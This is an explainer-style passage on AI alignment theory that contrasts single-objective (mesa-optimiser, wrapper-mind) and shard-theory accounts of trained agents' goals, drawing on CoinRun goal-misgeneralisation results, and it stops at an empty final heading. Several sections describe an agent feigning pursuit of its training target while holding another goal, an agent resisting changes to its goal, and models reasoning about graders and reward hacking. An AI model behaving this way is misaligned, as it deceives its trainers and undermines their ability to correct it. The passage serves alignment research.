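# One internal objective or several context-dependent goals: two models of what a trained planning agent optimises

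## What it means for a trained agent to have a goal

A neural network that learns by trial and error can learn to plan, which means choosing its present actions using an internal representation of future actions or their results. AI safety researchers disagree about what goals such plans serve. Suppose an agent heads for a coin in one level of a video game and for the far wall in the next. Its goal may have changed between levels, or it may have had one goal all along while only its circumstances changed. In the same way, a commuter who drives on Monday and takes the train on Tuesday wants to get to work on both days.

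On the single-objective model, a trained agent ranks its plans by one fixed criterion in every situation. On the contextual-goals model, the agent has learned several goals, and the situation determines which of them influence the plan and how strongly. The difference matters when predicting what an agent will do outside the conditions of its training. Someone who knows the single criterion can work out what the agent will try to do in an untested situation, but if there are several goals, they also need to know what activates each one.

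### Policy, reward and planning

The agents discussed here learn by reinforcement. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, quotes a textbook that describes reinforcement learning as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This mapping is the policy, and here a neural network computes it. The training process uses the reward to strengthen or weaken behaviour. After a high-reward episode, the learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the actions that led to the reward more likely in similar situations.

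Turner argues that training an agent to maximise reward does not generally make it want reward. He imagines a person who trains an agent by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Those did not include computations about the button, so training has given the agent no reason to seize the button for its own sake, even if it later works out what the button does. Turner restricts the argument to training methods that adjust the policy directly, without a learned model of the environment, and he accepts that some agents may come to care about reward, probably weakly. The present question requires only the weaker claim that a trained network's goal, if it has one, can differ from the reward used to train it.

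A network can earn high reward without planning. A handful of fixed rules, for example, will play perfect tic-tac-toe. Among systems that do plan, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching. It defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as a process that generates several partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. A chess program that tries out thousands of continuations is searching. A network might instead improve a single plan step by step, without comparing it with alternatives. Search requires some measure for ranking plans, which a network that only refines a single plan may not contain.

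### One criterion or several

The vocabulary of the single-objective model comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. The learning algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through settings of the network's weights. The paper calls this algorithm the base optimiser and its criterion the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected total reward. Sometimes the trained network also runs a search of its own, say over routes through a maze. The network is then a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is the paper's counterpart to *meta*, meaning "below" instead of "above"), and the criterion by which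 it ranks its options is its mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

The mesa-objective is whatever criterion the learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, found that gave good results in training, so it may differ from the training reward. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. An agent that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things would earn the same reward there. After training, the reward no longer affects what either agent does, and each acts on its mesa-objective. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first agent would look for a route to a door and the second for a route to a red object.

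By this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal workings, not its effects. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching and the cap does none.

In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hubinger said that once a model selects among many possibilities by some criterion, that criterion "has become an objective of sorts". This does not settle whether the criterion stays the same from one situation to the next, and so whether the model has a single goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

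The rival model comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human values. According to a summary of their idea by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), values are "shards", influences on decisions that past reinforcement formed and that particular contexts activate. For example, a person might be drawn to friends because seeing a friend smile was rewarding in the past. An artificial agent of this kind would contain many such influences, only some of them active at any moment, with no single criterion governing them all.

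### The CoinRun agents

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained real agents that went wrong in a similar way to the hypothetical agent that runs to red objects. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its trainers intended. It differs from incompetence, where an agent in unfamiliar surroundings dies, gets stuck or wanders about.

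Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always beside the end wall, then moved it to random reachable places. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In every training level, getting the coin and getting to the end had required the same actions, so the reward could not have favoured one goal over the other.

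The result depends heavily on the training levels. When the experimenters placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of them, the failure became much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins wherever they were placed.

It is harder to tell whether the agents were completely indifferent to the coin. An agent that cannot see the coin will still often run into it on its way through the level. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this would happen, and their agents missed the coin less often than the estimate implied. Similarly, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, but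 the figures are also consistent with a weak tendency to seek the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal test for whether an agent that fails is still pursuing something. It compares two explanations of the path the agent takes. On the first, the path comes from an "agent" that pursues some reward function R; on the second, from a "device", a policy that follows its rules without pursuing anything:

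P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | R) · P(R), summed over possible reward functions R

P(path | device) = Σ P(path | d) · P(d), summed over possible devices d

One common choice makes P(path | R) proportional to exp(R(path)), so paths with more of the supposed reward are exponentially more likely. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little of the true reward while the first probability, on average, exceeds the second. In a small grid world where the authors could compute both, a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was about 0.07. The authors say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

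### A summary of behaviour or a cause of it

That test uses only the path, and it treats a goal as a summary that predicts behaviour. People often use the word this way, as when they say that a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a definition of the same type, in which a decision is directed towards a goal to the extent that the hypothesis that the agent is optimising for that goal predicts the decision well. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze scores lowest for the goal of reaching the cheese, and a mouse that takes the single best route scores highest. Hubinger and colleagues call a goal in this sense the "behavioral objective". They distinguish it from the mesa-objective because even a brick has a behavioral objective, since it behaves exactly as if its aim were to behave like a brick.

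Several summaries of an agent's goal can fit the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Langosco and colleagues encountered the same problem with agents that had to collect keys and earned reward for opening chests with them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to gather every key before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe this as one simple objective, to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, but a reader could equally describe it as two objectives of unequal strength.

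Well-chosen experiments can rule out some explanations of an agent's behaviour. Psychologists separate goals from habits by changing the outcome of a familiar action. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a version in which a rat has learned where in a maze to find water, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little new training, that is evidence that it had a goal, whereas continuing to go there suggests a habit. But behaviour fully identifies a goal only under strong assumptions, which *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists: the agent observes everything relevant, maximises a utility function optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments at will. The assumption of perfect generalisation is already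 doubtful for the CoinRun agents, which may have failed to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place.

In the mechanistic sense, a goal is a component inside the network that causes its behaviour. Researchers often look for one by training a probe, a simple model that reads a piece of information out of the network's activations. Taufeeque and colleagues stress that finding the information is not enough, because a network can contain information it never uses. They therefore also edit the activations while the network runs and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

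The CoinRun agents show why the second step matters. Each had a policy and a critic, which learns a value function, an estimate of how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the experimenters built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, but the policy took the agent straight through it in all 114 cases. Someone who had found the critic and taken its estimates for the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

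Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, report a case where the edit does change behaviour. They asked a language model to write code that carried out several tasks in order, and found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose outputs encode the next task before the model begins to write it. When they copied that encoding into a half-written program in another programming language, the model carried out the same task there in roughly nine trials out of ten, as judged by another language model, with partial matches counted as successes. This is good evidence of an internal cause, but a limited one. The prompt listed the tasks, so the heads encode a current instruction, not a lasting preference produced by training. The model also still mostly succeeded when the researchers cut these 122 heads off from the text of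 the task, and its performance fell sharply only when they did the same to a wider set of 250.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the mechanistic approach escapes the problems of the behavioural one, since a researcher must still decide what an internal state means. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their objection is strongest against naming a goal, such as "cheese" as opposed to "food", and weaker against the question that divides the two models, which is whether the same component ranks an agent's plans in two different situations. An experimenter can test that by editing the component in both situations, without deciding what to call it.

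The dispute between the single-objective and contextual-goals models is mainly about goals in this mechanistic sense, but much of the evidence is about behaviour. An agent that passes the coin and runs to the end of the level could be comparing routes by how far right they lead. It could also have no plans, only a tendency to keep moving right and a set of well-practised jumps. Or it could have a strong pull to the right and a weak one towards the coin, which seldom determines what it does. Langosco and colleagues did not claim to have settled which of these is true, and wrote that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization".

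## The case for one internal objective

The case for a single internal objective is mostly theoretical and rests on two arguments about what training is likely to produce. The first, from compression, is that in a varied environment a search procedure with a criterion is a shorter solution than a table of responses, and also works in situations the table doesn't cover. The second, from selection, is that training keeps changing an agent until some part of it reliably steers the rest towards what training rewards.

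### Why a compact network might search

The learning algorithm can find good responses during training and tune them into the network's weights, or the trained network can find good actions when it acts, by searching for a plan that suits the situation. Hubinger and colleagues measure the work of finding good actions in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. A search has to deal only with the present situation, whereas tuned responses have to cover every situation the agent might meet. The network can also start searching as soon as it meets a situation that never came up in training, while the learning algorithm can correct a bad response only after the agent has made it.

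A toy model in their paper makes the trade-off explicit. An environment comes in N versions, each of which requires a completely different policy. The learning algorithm has P bits of optimisation to spend. Building a network that can do x bits of search whenever it acts costs f(x) of them, and the learning algorithm divides the remainder among the N versions. Each version then receives this many bits in total:

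(P − f(x)) / N + x

The model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this sum largest. As an invented example, suppose that P is 1,000 and that a 20-bit search takes 400 bits to build. With 10 versions, tuning alone gives each version 100 bits, while search plus the remaining tuning gives 80. With 1,000 versions, tuning alone gives each version 1 bit, while search plus the remaining tuning gives 20.6. Search gives more bits per version whenever there are more than 20 versions.

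Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. Real situations overlap, so a response tuned for one often helps in another, and the network's computing power limits how much it can search. Both facts mean that situations must be more varied before search becomes worthwhile, but more variety still favours search.

Another argument, based on compression, is that learning algorithms tend to find simple networks. A general procedure for finding paths takes much less space to write down than a list of every turn in a long maze, and it solves other mazes too. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if the pressure towards short descriptions were strong enough, training on one maze could produce a network that can solve them all. Similarly, chess positions differ greatly, but a single strategy, tree search guided by rules of thumb, works well on all of them. Compression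 doesn't help a network that has to memorise random labels, because the labels share no structure.

The paper lists other conditions that make search more or less likely. A large network can represent more kinds of algorithm, and one with memory can carry intermediate results from one step to the next. Tasks that involve people may also help, since an agent that predicts how people plan could reuse the same machinery for its own plans. Search is less likely when tasks are narrow. A penalty on computing time also makes it less likely, because a network can save time by storing answers in advance. Training improves a network in small steps, so if part of a search algorithm is useless on its own, training might never produce the complete algorithm, even if it would perform well. The 2019 paper suggests that most networks at the time were probably collections of tuned heuristics, although researchers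 have since found some that plan.

### Several objectives can be compressed too

So far the argument supports search, which needs a criterion but not necessarily the same one every time. The argument can also be applied to the criterion itself. A network that stores one criterion and works out what it implies in each situation needs less space than one that stores a separate criterion for every kind of situation. On this view, a large collection of situational goals wastes space in the same way as the list of turns in the maze.

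However, a network can compress its objectives without reducing them to one. A search procedure is short because it generates plans from the situation instead of storing them, and a network could generate objectives the same way. It might store a few elements, such as ones for approaching food, avoiding injury and staying close to companions, and combine the ones the situation activates into an objective for the search. These elements would take little space to store, but the search would not use the same criterion in every situation. The whole argument for search is therefore compatible with contextual goals.

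One reply is that this disagreement is only about words. A person who likes to win tries for checkmate in chess and tries to score in football, and it seems reasonable to call winning the objective and checkmate its local version. Critics answer that something which generates goals is not itself a goal, just as a language model is not a collection of sentences. Defenders of the single objective respond that the same planning process derives each goal from a more general one. Someone who wants to win therefore wants to win at chess, then to win this game, to gain ground this turn, and to move this knight. The apparent generator of objectives would then be the most general stage of planning, with one objective at the top.

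A network could have one objective or several context-dependent goals, and which is more compact depends on what the training rewards have in common. If "win" describes all of them, the network saves space by storing that objective once and translating it for each game. If training rewards speed in one environment and caution in another for no common reason, a set of separate goals may be shorter than any formula that covers both. Compression is therefore a good argument against a separate objective for every situation, but a much weaker argument for exactly one objective.

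It is also unclear what counts as short, because a procedure that takes a few lines of code may take many weights. A network that passes information through its layers once, without loops, has to lay out each round of a search in separate layers. Evidence that networks tend to learn simple functions therefore does not show that a search with an objective is simple to implement in a network. This problem is less serious for networks with memory, which can apply the same weights again at each step.

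### The argument from selection

In the essay *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, Thane Ruthenis argues for a stronger conclusion, that training pushes agents toward becoming wrapper-minds. A wrapper-mind is an agent whose thinking all serves one fixed goal that nothing inside it can revise. Ruthenis describes it as a general-purpose problem-solving algorithm attached to an unchanging value function.

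Training changes whatever in an agent causes poor results, so the corrections become smaller as the agent improves. In a simple environment, a set of heuristics may be enough to end them, and Ruthenis accepts that heuristics are often faster than explicit pursuit of a goal and work just as well. But if the environment is too varied for the agent's memory to hold heuristics for all of it, any fixed set will fail somewhere, and training will correct the agent again. To avoid this, the agent needs a component that produces new heuristics in unfamiliar situations. These heuristics have to serve the training target or something closely correlated with it, because otherwise the agent would do badly and training would alter the component. On this argument, training should move towards an agent with a component that re-aims it at a correlate of the target in every new situation and can overrule old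 heuristics when they stop working.

Ruthenis uses "target" to mean the goal that the rewards point to, such as winning a race, and does not predict an agent whose goal is the reward signal itself.

A further step in the argument is meant to show why the agent would pursue no other goal. In some training situations the agent has barely enough resources to succeed, so any effort it puts into another goal leads to failure and correction. For example, a racing boat might learn to turn a circle before each race. It sometimes wins anyway, so training reinforces the circling along with the racing. But the circles vary in size, and the boat wins more often after small ones, so training favours ever smaller circles until the boat stops circling.

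Ruthenis does not expect training to produce a pure wrapper-mind. In the essay, shards are a real stage in an agent's development, and that development may stop halfway, as it did in humans.

### Situations that training does not correct

Commenters on the essay objected that the argument risks being circular. If an agent turned out to have several goals, a defender of the argument could always say that the training had not been varied enough. The claim would then be that enough selection for a single goal produces a single goal. Ruthenis answered by defining sufficient variety without reference to the agent's goals. Under this definition, an environment is varied enough when the agent cannot store all the heuristics it needs and has to derive new ones as it acts. This meets the objection, since an experimenter could in principle measure both the agent's memory and the demands of the environment.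 But it shows only that the agent must be able to adapt, which is weaker than the original claim because its adaptations need not all serve one goal.

Training can respond only to what the agent does, which is a more serious problem for the claim that corrections continue until the agent is aimed at the target. Suppose an agent had bad luck a few times on the left-hand path at a fork, and now always goes right. Training never corrects it, even if the left-hand path leads to more reward. In a harder case from the discussion, someone rewards a strong chess program only for sending its king unprotected towards enemy pawns. The program has already learned to protect its king, so it never reaches the rewarded position and the new reward has no effect. Either agent could go through training without further correction and without a goal that matches the target. So could an agent with several contextual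 goals that together succeed in every situation training presents.

Ruthenis replied that these are failures to approach an ideal. Training that aims at a very capable agent must encourage curiosity, because the agent has to discover unusual strategies, and a curious agent will tend to find the rewards it has been missing. Ruthenis also argued that if an agent has several goals that together always point at the target, it either behaves exactly like an agent with a single objective or does worse, in which case training corrects it. The point about curiosity is reasonable, but the second argument allows for two designs that behave identically throughout training. Correction cannot favour either of them, and they may still act differently afterwards. The argument therefore supports only a tendency for training to weaken goals that regularly reduce reward in situations the agent visits. Training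 has no such effect on a goal that does not reduce reward, or on one that those situations never activate.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that performs close enough to optimally across a wide enough variety of simple goals must have learned to predict its environment accurately, and that a researcher can extract this predictive model from the agent's policy. This lends some support to the general form of the selection argument, that varied demands can force an agent to have a particular internal structure. But the proof does not show that the agent has a single objective, because an agent can use the same world model to pursue one goal or many.

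*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) gives related theorems in which the choice of tasks determines the structure that an agent needs. When the tasks mix several regimes, or sets of conditions, good performance requires an internal state that is sensitive to the regime. This is consistent with both models, since an agent with one objective has to know which conditions apply in order to pursue it, and an agent with several goals could use the same state to activate the right ones. The paper also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) calls the ideal of a universally competent agent "generically unattainable" in a world too big for the agent. Ruthenis's argument requires only enough variety to exhaust the agent's memory, not universal coverage. But the pressure that was supposed to keep the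 agent's aim constant extends only as far as the coverage does.

### An objective that is not the target

Even if training produced a single objective, it might be the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues' agent that looks for red things instead of doors earns full reward as long as every door is red. A more capable agent could have an unrelated objective, understand what training rewards, and act to earn that reward for as long as doing so served its objective. One commenter on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argued that the selection argument cannot rule out a wrong objective, because the results in training would be equally good in every case.

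Ruthenis replied that an agent that works out the target and acts on it in effect pursues the target, with fewer exceptions as training becomes more varied. The commenter answered that the agent would pursue the target only superficially, since it would drop the target as soon as it could gain by doing so. Ruthenis agreed that training could fail in this way, and claimed only that the agent's objective would tend to correlate more closely with the target.

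The objection refutes the claim that training instils the target it rewards. This matters a great deal for safety, but much less for the choice between the two models, because an agent that ranks every plan by how much red it leads to has a single objective, just as one that ranks them by doors does. The claim that the agent ends up with one criterion needs separate support.

### The goal generator

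An agent that always had the same objective might still behave very differently from one situation to the next. To explain how, Ruthenis imagines an agent that has trained on thousands of games and can win at one it has never seen. The agent explores the new game and builds a model of how the game works. A component that Ruthenis calls the goal generator uses this model to produce a goal, which might be capturing a flag in one game and surviving as long as possible in another. The agent then plans how to achieve that goal. Since the goals keep amounting to some version of winning, even in unfamiliar games, Ruthenis infers that the generator derives them from one constant representation.

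The critic in the discussion thought that the goal generator sounded a lot like a set of shards. If the agent sees armed players in red and blue, it may recall that shooting at the other team worked in similar games, and try that. It doesn't need a stored idea of winning to do this. Nor would a stored idea of winning help in a game that looks like a shooting game but rewards players for standing still for 30 seconds. The agent would have to try things and see what earned points, which an agent with several goals can also do. This weakens the inference considerably, because familiar cues can explain the agent's success when a new game resembles old ones, and feedback can explain it when the game does not.

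Local goals can also share a theme without coming from a single underlying goal. Animals eat, rest, flee from predators and care for their young, all of which usually help them to pass on their genes. The critic imagined an animal that learns it can clone itself. This would matter greatly to the animal if genetic success were its constant goal, but if it had only the separate goals, it would carry on eating and resting as before. In that case, "pursuing genetic success" would accurately summarise its behaviour in ordinary conditions, even though the animal had no such goal.

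The critic's final objection was that the component which devises new heuristics could be a neutral tool that accepts whatever goal the rest of the agent supplies. Better problem-solving helps with almost any goal, so training would improve the tool without tying it to one. A constant focus on the race might even get in the way once the agent has worked out that it needs to build a faster boat. Ruthenis accepted that the tool would be flexible, but argued that training would still shape how the agent uses it. Winning races with the tool earns reward, so training strengthens both the tool and the habit of using it for racing, while using it to turn more elegant circles earns no reward and strengthens neither. After many episodes, the agent would have a general tool that it used almost exclusively for racing.

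This reply is strongest if the agent's weights change only in response to a reward at the end of each episode. Many methods also use a learned value function to update the network during the episode, and can do so when no reward arrives. The critic argued that this lets an agent get better at things the reward does not measure. That slightly overstates the case, since the value function itself learns from reward, but improvement does become less closely tied to reward. Networks with memory can also learn within an episode without any change to their weights. Ruthenis had not considered such training when writing the essay, and called the issue a crux. If agents can learn early on to improve by standards that training does not reward, Ruthenis would expect to move towards shard theory. The CoinRun agents do not meet the conditions under which the reply is strongest, because their training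 used the critic network's value estimates as well as the reward.

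## The case for several goals activated by context

The selection argument is about where training ends up if it corrects an agent for long enough. Shard theorists instead start with what a single reward changes inside the agent. They hold that a reward strengthens whatever computations were active shortly before it, and that these computations become active again mainly in similar situations. An agent rewarded many times in different circumstances should therefore have many goals, each tied to the circumstances in which the agent learned it.

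### From a taste of juice to a goal

Pope and Turner illustrate the theory with a baby that learns to seek juice. The baby has an innate reward circuit that responds to the taste of sugar but cannot recognise juice or a bottle. At first its movements are mostly random. Suppose it sees a bottle, swings an arm towards it and gets some juice on its tongue. The reward circuit fires and triggers credit assignment, which selects recent computations to strengthen. It strengthens the one that moved the arm when the baby saw the bottle, so the baby becomes more likely to reach out when it sees a bottle.

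If reaching works again, the computation grows stronger, and other computations combine with it. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, describes a baby whose crying brings a lollipop close enough to grab. The reward strengthens both the crying and the grabbing, and the baby begins to do them in sequence. Rewards can strengthen thoughts as well as movements. In the smiling friend example that CHAI summarises, the reward strengthens computations that include deciding to meet the friend and telling a joke.

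Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict what it will see and feel next, and so builds a world model in which juice is a kind of thing and not just a patch of colour. Computations that first responded to the colour can come to use this concept as input. The baby may then try to get juice from an unfamiliar cup or a closed fridge. In the theory's terms, it now has a juice shard, which is directed at juice rather than at a sweet taste or the firing of the reward circuit.

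The theory predicts several goals because credit assignment is imprecise. The overview suggests that the brain might strengthen everything that was active in the past 30 seconds, except what was already active just before then. Such a rule would simultaneously strengthen computations about the juice, the bottle and the parent who brought it. A random twitch that came before the juice would soon lose its advantage, because twitches do not reliably lead to reward, but anything that regularly accompanies reward would keep gaining strength. The overview contrasts this with the view that an agent learns a single, more or less arbitrary stand-in for reward.

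The CoinRun agents are a rough test of whether credit assignment is imprecise. If it is, they should have learned some attraction to both the coin and the end of the level. The small surplus of coins they collected is consistent with a weak attraction to the coin but doesn't establish it. Imprecise credit assignment explains how several goals arise, but not whether they last. That depends on whether they reduce the agent's reward, as circling did for Ruthenis's racing boat.

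### Why the goal is not reward

The baby's reward circuit produces a goal about juice rather than about reward, which illustrates Turner's general point. *Reward is not the optimization target* also answers a mathematical argument for the opposite view. Convergence theorems give conditions under which a reinforcement learning algorithm is certain to learn the policy that earns the most reward. Turner argues that if these guarantees applied to people, it would follow that "your learning algorithm can force you to become a drug addict". But the theorems typically assume that the agent tries every action in every situation repeatedly. A person who foresees addiction refuses the first dose, so the drug never reinforces the habit of taking it. A robot couldn't try every action either, because some would destroy it.

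*when is reward ever the optimization target* records that the pseudonymous writer gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Part of the disagreement depends on the type of agent. An agent built to search for the actions with the highest predicted reward has a single criterion by design. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) notes that shard theory assumes people will build advanced AI that is entirely, or at least primarily, model-free. Model-free agents have no learned model of the environment, and they are the kind Turner had in mind.

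Language models have since provided evidence that agents can come to reason about reward. Researchers at OpenAI wrote in 2026 that partly trained versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. They consider this evidence of reward-seeking but a poor measure of it, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. Turner, in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, separates such findings from the original claim. A model can exploit a badly specified task to score well in an unintended way without aiming at the score.

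OpenAI's definition of a reward-seeker leaves this open, since it also covers models that seek approval to protect some other objective. The finding still makes it harder to treat reward as an unlikely goal. It is less of a problem for the contextual-goals model, because pleasing a grader could be one of several goals, activated by signs of grading. If an agent pursued the grader's approval in every situation, including those with no sign of a grader, that would be evidence against the contextual-goals model.

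### How a shard influences a plan

A reaching reflex acts directly on the arm. To explain planning, shard theorists say that shards "bid" for plans, meaning that they have a learned influence on the planner, the part of the agent that works out sequences of actions. An active juice shard influences the planner in whatever ways made juice-getting plans more likely in the past. For instance, it might bring back a memory of drinking juice if such memories have tended to lead to plans that ended in juice. It has no learned tendency to draw the planner's attention to a particular cupboard if doing so has never led to juice.

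In a 2023 interview on AXRP, Pope said that shards can affect which options occur to a person and which option the person then chooses. Asked whether the same shard could do both, Pope declined to answer, saying that no evidence favoured one arrangement over another.

The theory also leaves open how much weight each bid has and how the bids combine. One simple possibility, offered here only as an illustration, is that the planner gives each plan a score:

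score(plan) = Σ wᵢ(situation) · vᵢ(plan), summed over the shards i

Here vᵢ is how strongly shard i favours the plan, and wᵢ is how active that shard is. Suppose the baby has a juice shard and a company shard, both with a weight of 1. Drinking alone gets 10 from the juice shard and 0 from the company shard. Asking an adult to pour juice gets 7 and 6, and playing with the adult gets 0 and 10. The baby asks for juice, which scores 13 against 10 for each of the other plans. Now the adult puts the bottle in a cupboard, and the baby remembers where it is. If the juice shard's weight falls to zero when the bottle is out of sight, asking for juice scores 6 and the baby plays instead. If the weights never change, the baby still asks for juice.

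If the weights an agent places on two goals are constant, it has a single criterion with two terms and so fits the single-objective model. Its goals are contextual if those weights change with the situation while its beliefs about the likely results of each plan stay the same.

Other ways of combining bids would produce different behaviour. In the lamprey, a parasitic fish, separate brain regions for tracking prey, fleeing and other behaviours are thought to send competing signals to the striatum, which lets only the strongest one through. If the baby's brain worked like this and its juice shard were slightly stronger, the baby would drink alone, even though asking an adult would satisfy both shards better. The bidding account doesn't specify which rule an artificial planner would learn, so we can't yet use it to predict what an agent will do when two of its goals conflict.

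### Utility functions and subagents

The usual rational-agent model gives an agent a utility function, which assigns a value to every outcome, and a good procedure for finding actions that lead to valuable outcomes. One alternative gives the agent several shards, which are goals activated by context. A baby with several shards may turn to an interesting adult, then to some juice, then back to the adult, and get little from either. A second alternative divides the agent into subagents, each fairly rational and with its own utility function.

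Shards need not be as capable as subagents. A shard may be inactive most of the time and respond only to one type of bottle. By default it does no planning of its own, and several shards can share a world model. Shards must also come from past reinforcement, while many accounts of subagents allow some innate desires. Some of these accounts also include habitual parts that only repeat strategies that worked before, which makes the contrast with shards less sharp.

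Pope's main evidence against a single utility function is a kind of self-control. Someone who is trying to stay fit hides a packet of Oreos. If the person had fixed values for fitness and for biscuits, they would weigh one against the other and gain nothing by hiding the packet. Pope's explanation is that thinking about the future activates one set of shards and the sight of an Oreo activates another. While the first set is active, the person hides the packet to keep the second inactive. *Shard Theory* explains in a similar way why someone might turn down the best law school that accepts them, for fear that it would make them more selfish.

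These cases count against a single criterion that controls everything a person does. But the person could have one goal, fitness, and a habit of eating any biscuit within reach. Hiding the packet would then protect the goal from the habit. Showing that both influences are goals would take evidence that each can direct new plans, for example that the sight of an Oreo leads the person to work out how to open an unfamiliar tin.

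Shard theorists disagree about how far to reject utility functions. *Shard Theory* describes shards as what a utility function looks like in a brain too small to hold all of it, with each shard as one term of the function. Pope thinks that expected utility is the wrong way to describe values. Almost anything maximises some function, just as even a brick has a behavioral objective. Machine learning researchers sometimes replace a neural network with an optimiser that produces exactly the same outputs by minimising an energy function. Such a network has an explicit objective in a formal sense, but Pope points out that we learn no more about its preferences from the energy function than from its weights.

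Pope acknowledged the obvious reply that a utility function, unlike an energy function, is supposed to rank states of the world. This good reply keeps the single-objective model from being trivially true, so the model's defenders have to find a criterion that ranks plans by their expected results and stays the same in every situation.

### Does a capable agent need a fixed goal?

The blogger nostalgebraist reached a similar position without relying on shard theory. In the 2022 essay *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, nostalgebraist questions the common assumption that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, would be a wrapper-mind. A wrapper-mind has an outermost process that uses a fixed goal to decide which of the mind's abilities to apply.

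The essay argues that the outer goal does little to explain what such a system can do. If an AI whose final goal is to make paperclips plays chess well, it does so because of its chess-playing routine, since the goal of making paperclips contains no information about how to win at chess. The same is true of more general skills, such as proving theorems or working out what other people are thinking, which people can use for many different purposes. Humans became far more capable than other apes even though people's goals change over time, often with their approval, so such a gain cannot require a fixed outer goal.

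The essay also answers two arguments for expecting an agent to have a single fixed final goal. The first is that such an agent would resist changes to its goal, because a changed goal would lead it to do things that its present goal ranks lower. This explains why the agent would keep a fixed goal, but not how it came to have one. The second is that intelligent agents can reason from means to ends across many areas of life. A person might play a chess move to win a tournament, then use the prize money to rent a car and buy milk. But making such plans doesn't require one overarching plan that directs everything else the person does.

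An agent with no outer goal needs another way to choose between its abilities. Pope suggested in the AXRP interview that an agent has rules for switching goals when a particular input or thought occurs. Pope's own goals at that moment were to explain the theory well, be technically accurate and not look stupid, rather than to choose each word for its effect on the long-term future of AI.

The human example is good evidence that a capable agent can do without a fixed goal. It is weaker evidence about what further training would produce, and Ruthenis can accept it because Ruthenis already accepts that human development stopped halfway. The essay also combines change over time with change between contexts. A person's ambitions may change over twenty years even if, at any one time, a single criterion ranks all their plans. That would refute the claim that goals never change, but it would not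 show that a person has different goals at work and at home on the same day. The argument about the outermost process is the important one for the contextual-goals model.

### What the theory predicts

Proponents have used the theory to predict that a trained agent will have more than one goal, with different situations activating different ones. Researchers should be able to predict which goal a situation will activate from the situations in which the agent earned reward during training. Each goal should also consist of smaller circuits that an experimenter can edit separately, so that changing some of them weakens or redirects one goal without affecting the others. Turner and colleagues later tested these predictions on a network that steers a mouse through mazes.

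When *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* appeared, almost nobody had studied the internals of reasonably large networks trained with reinforcement learning. It suggested that whether a network has one objective or several might depend on the type of network. In transformers, the networks behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, which could encourage separate circuits whose effects add up. Older image-processing networks build each layer's features from the previous layer's, which could make separate circuits less likely.

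Pope also predicts that useful AI systems will not pursue roughly the same thing in every context. The interview included an apparent exception, a language model that was trained too much to produce positive text and reportedly turned every conversation into a discussion of a wedding party. If it couldn't, it ended the document and began a new one about a wedding party. Pope's point was that nobody would want such a model, but Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, observed that changing the subject to weddings takes some flexibility because each conversation presents a different problem. The example suggests that reward can lead a network to pursue one thing in every context, and that how useful the network remains depends on what that thing is.

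### Could any result count against it?

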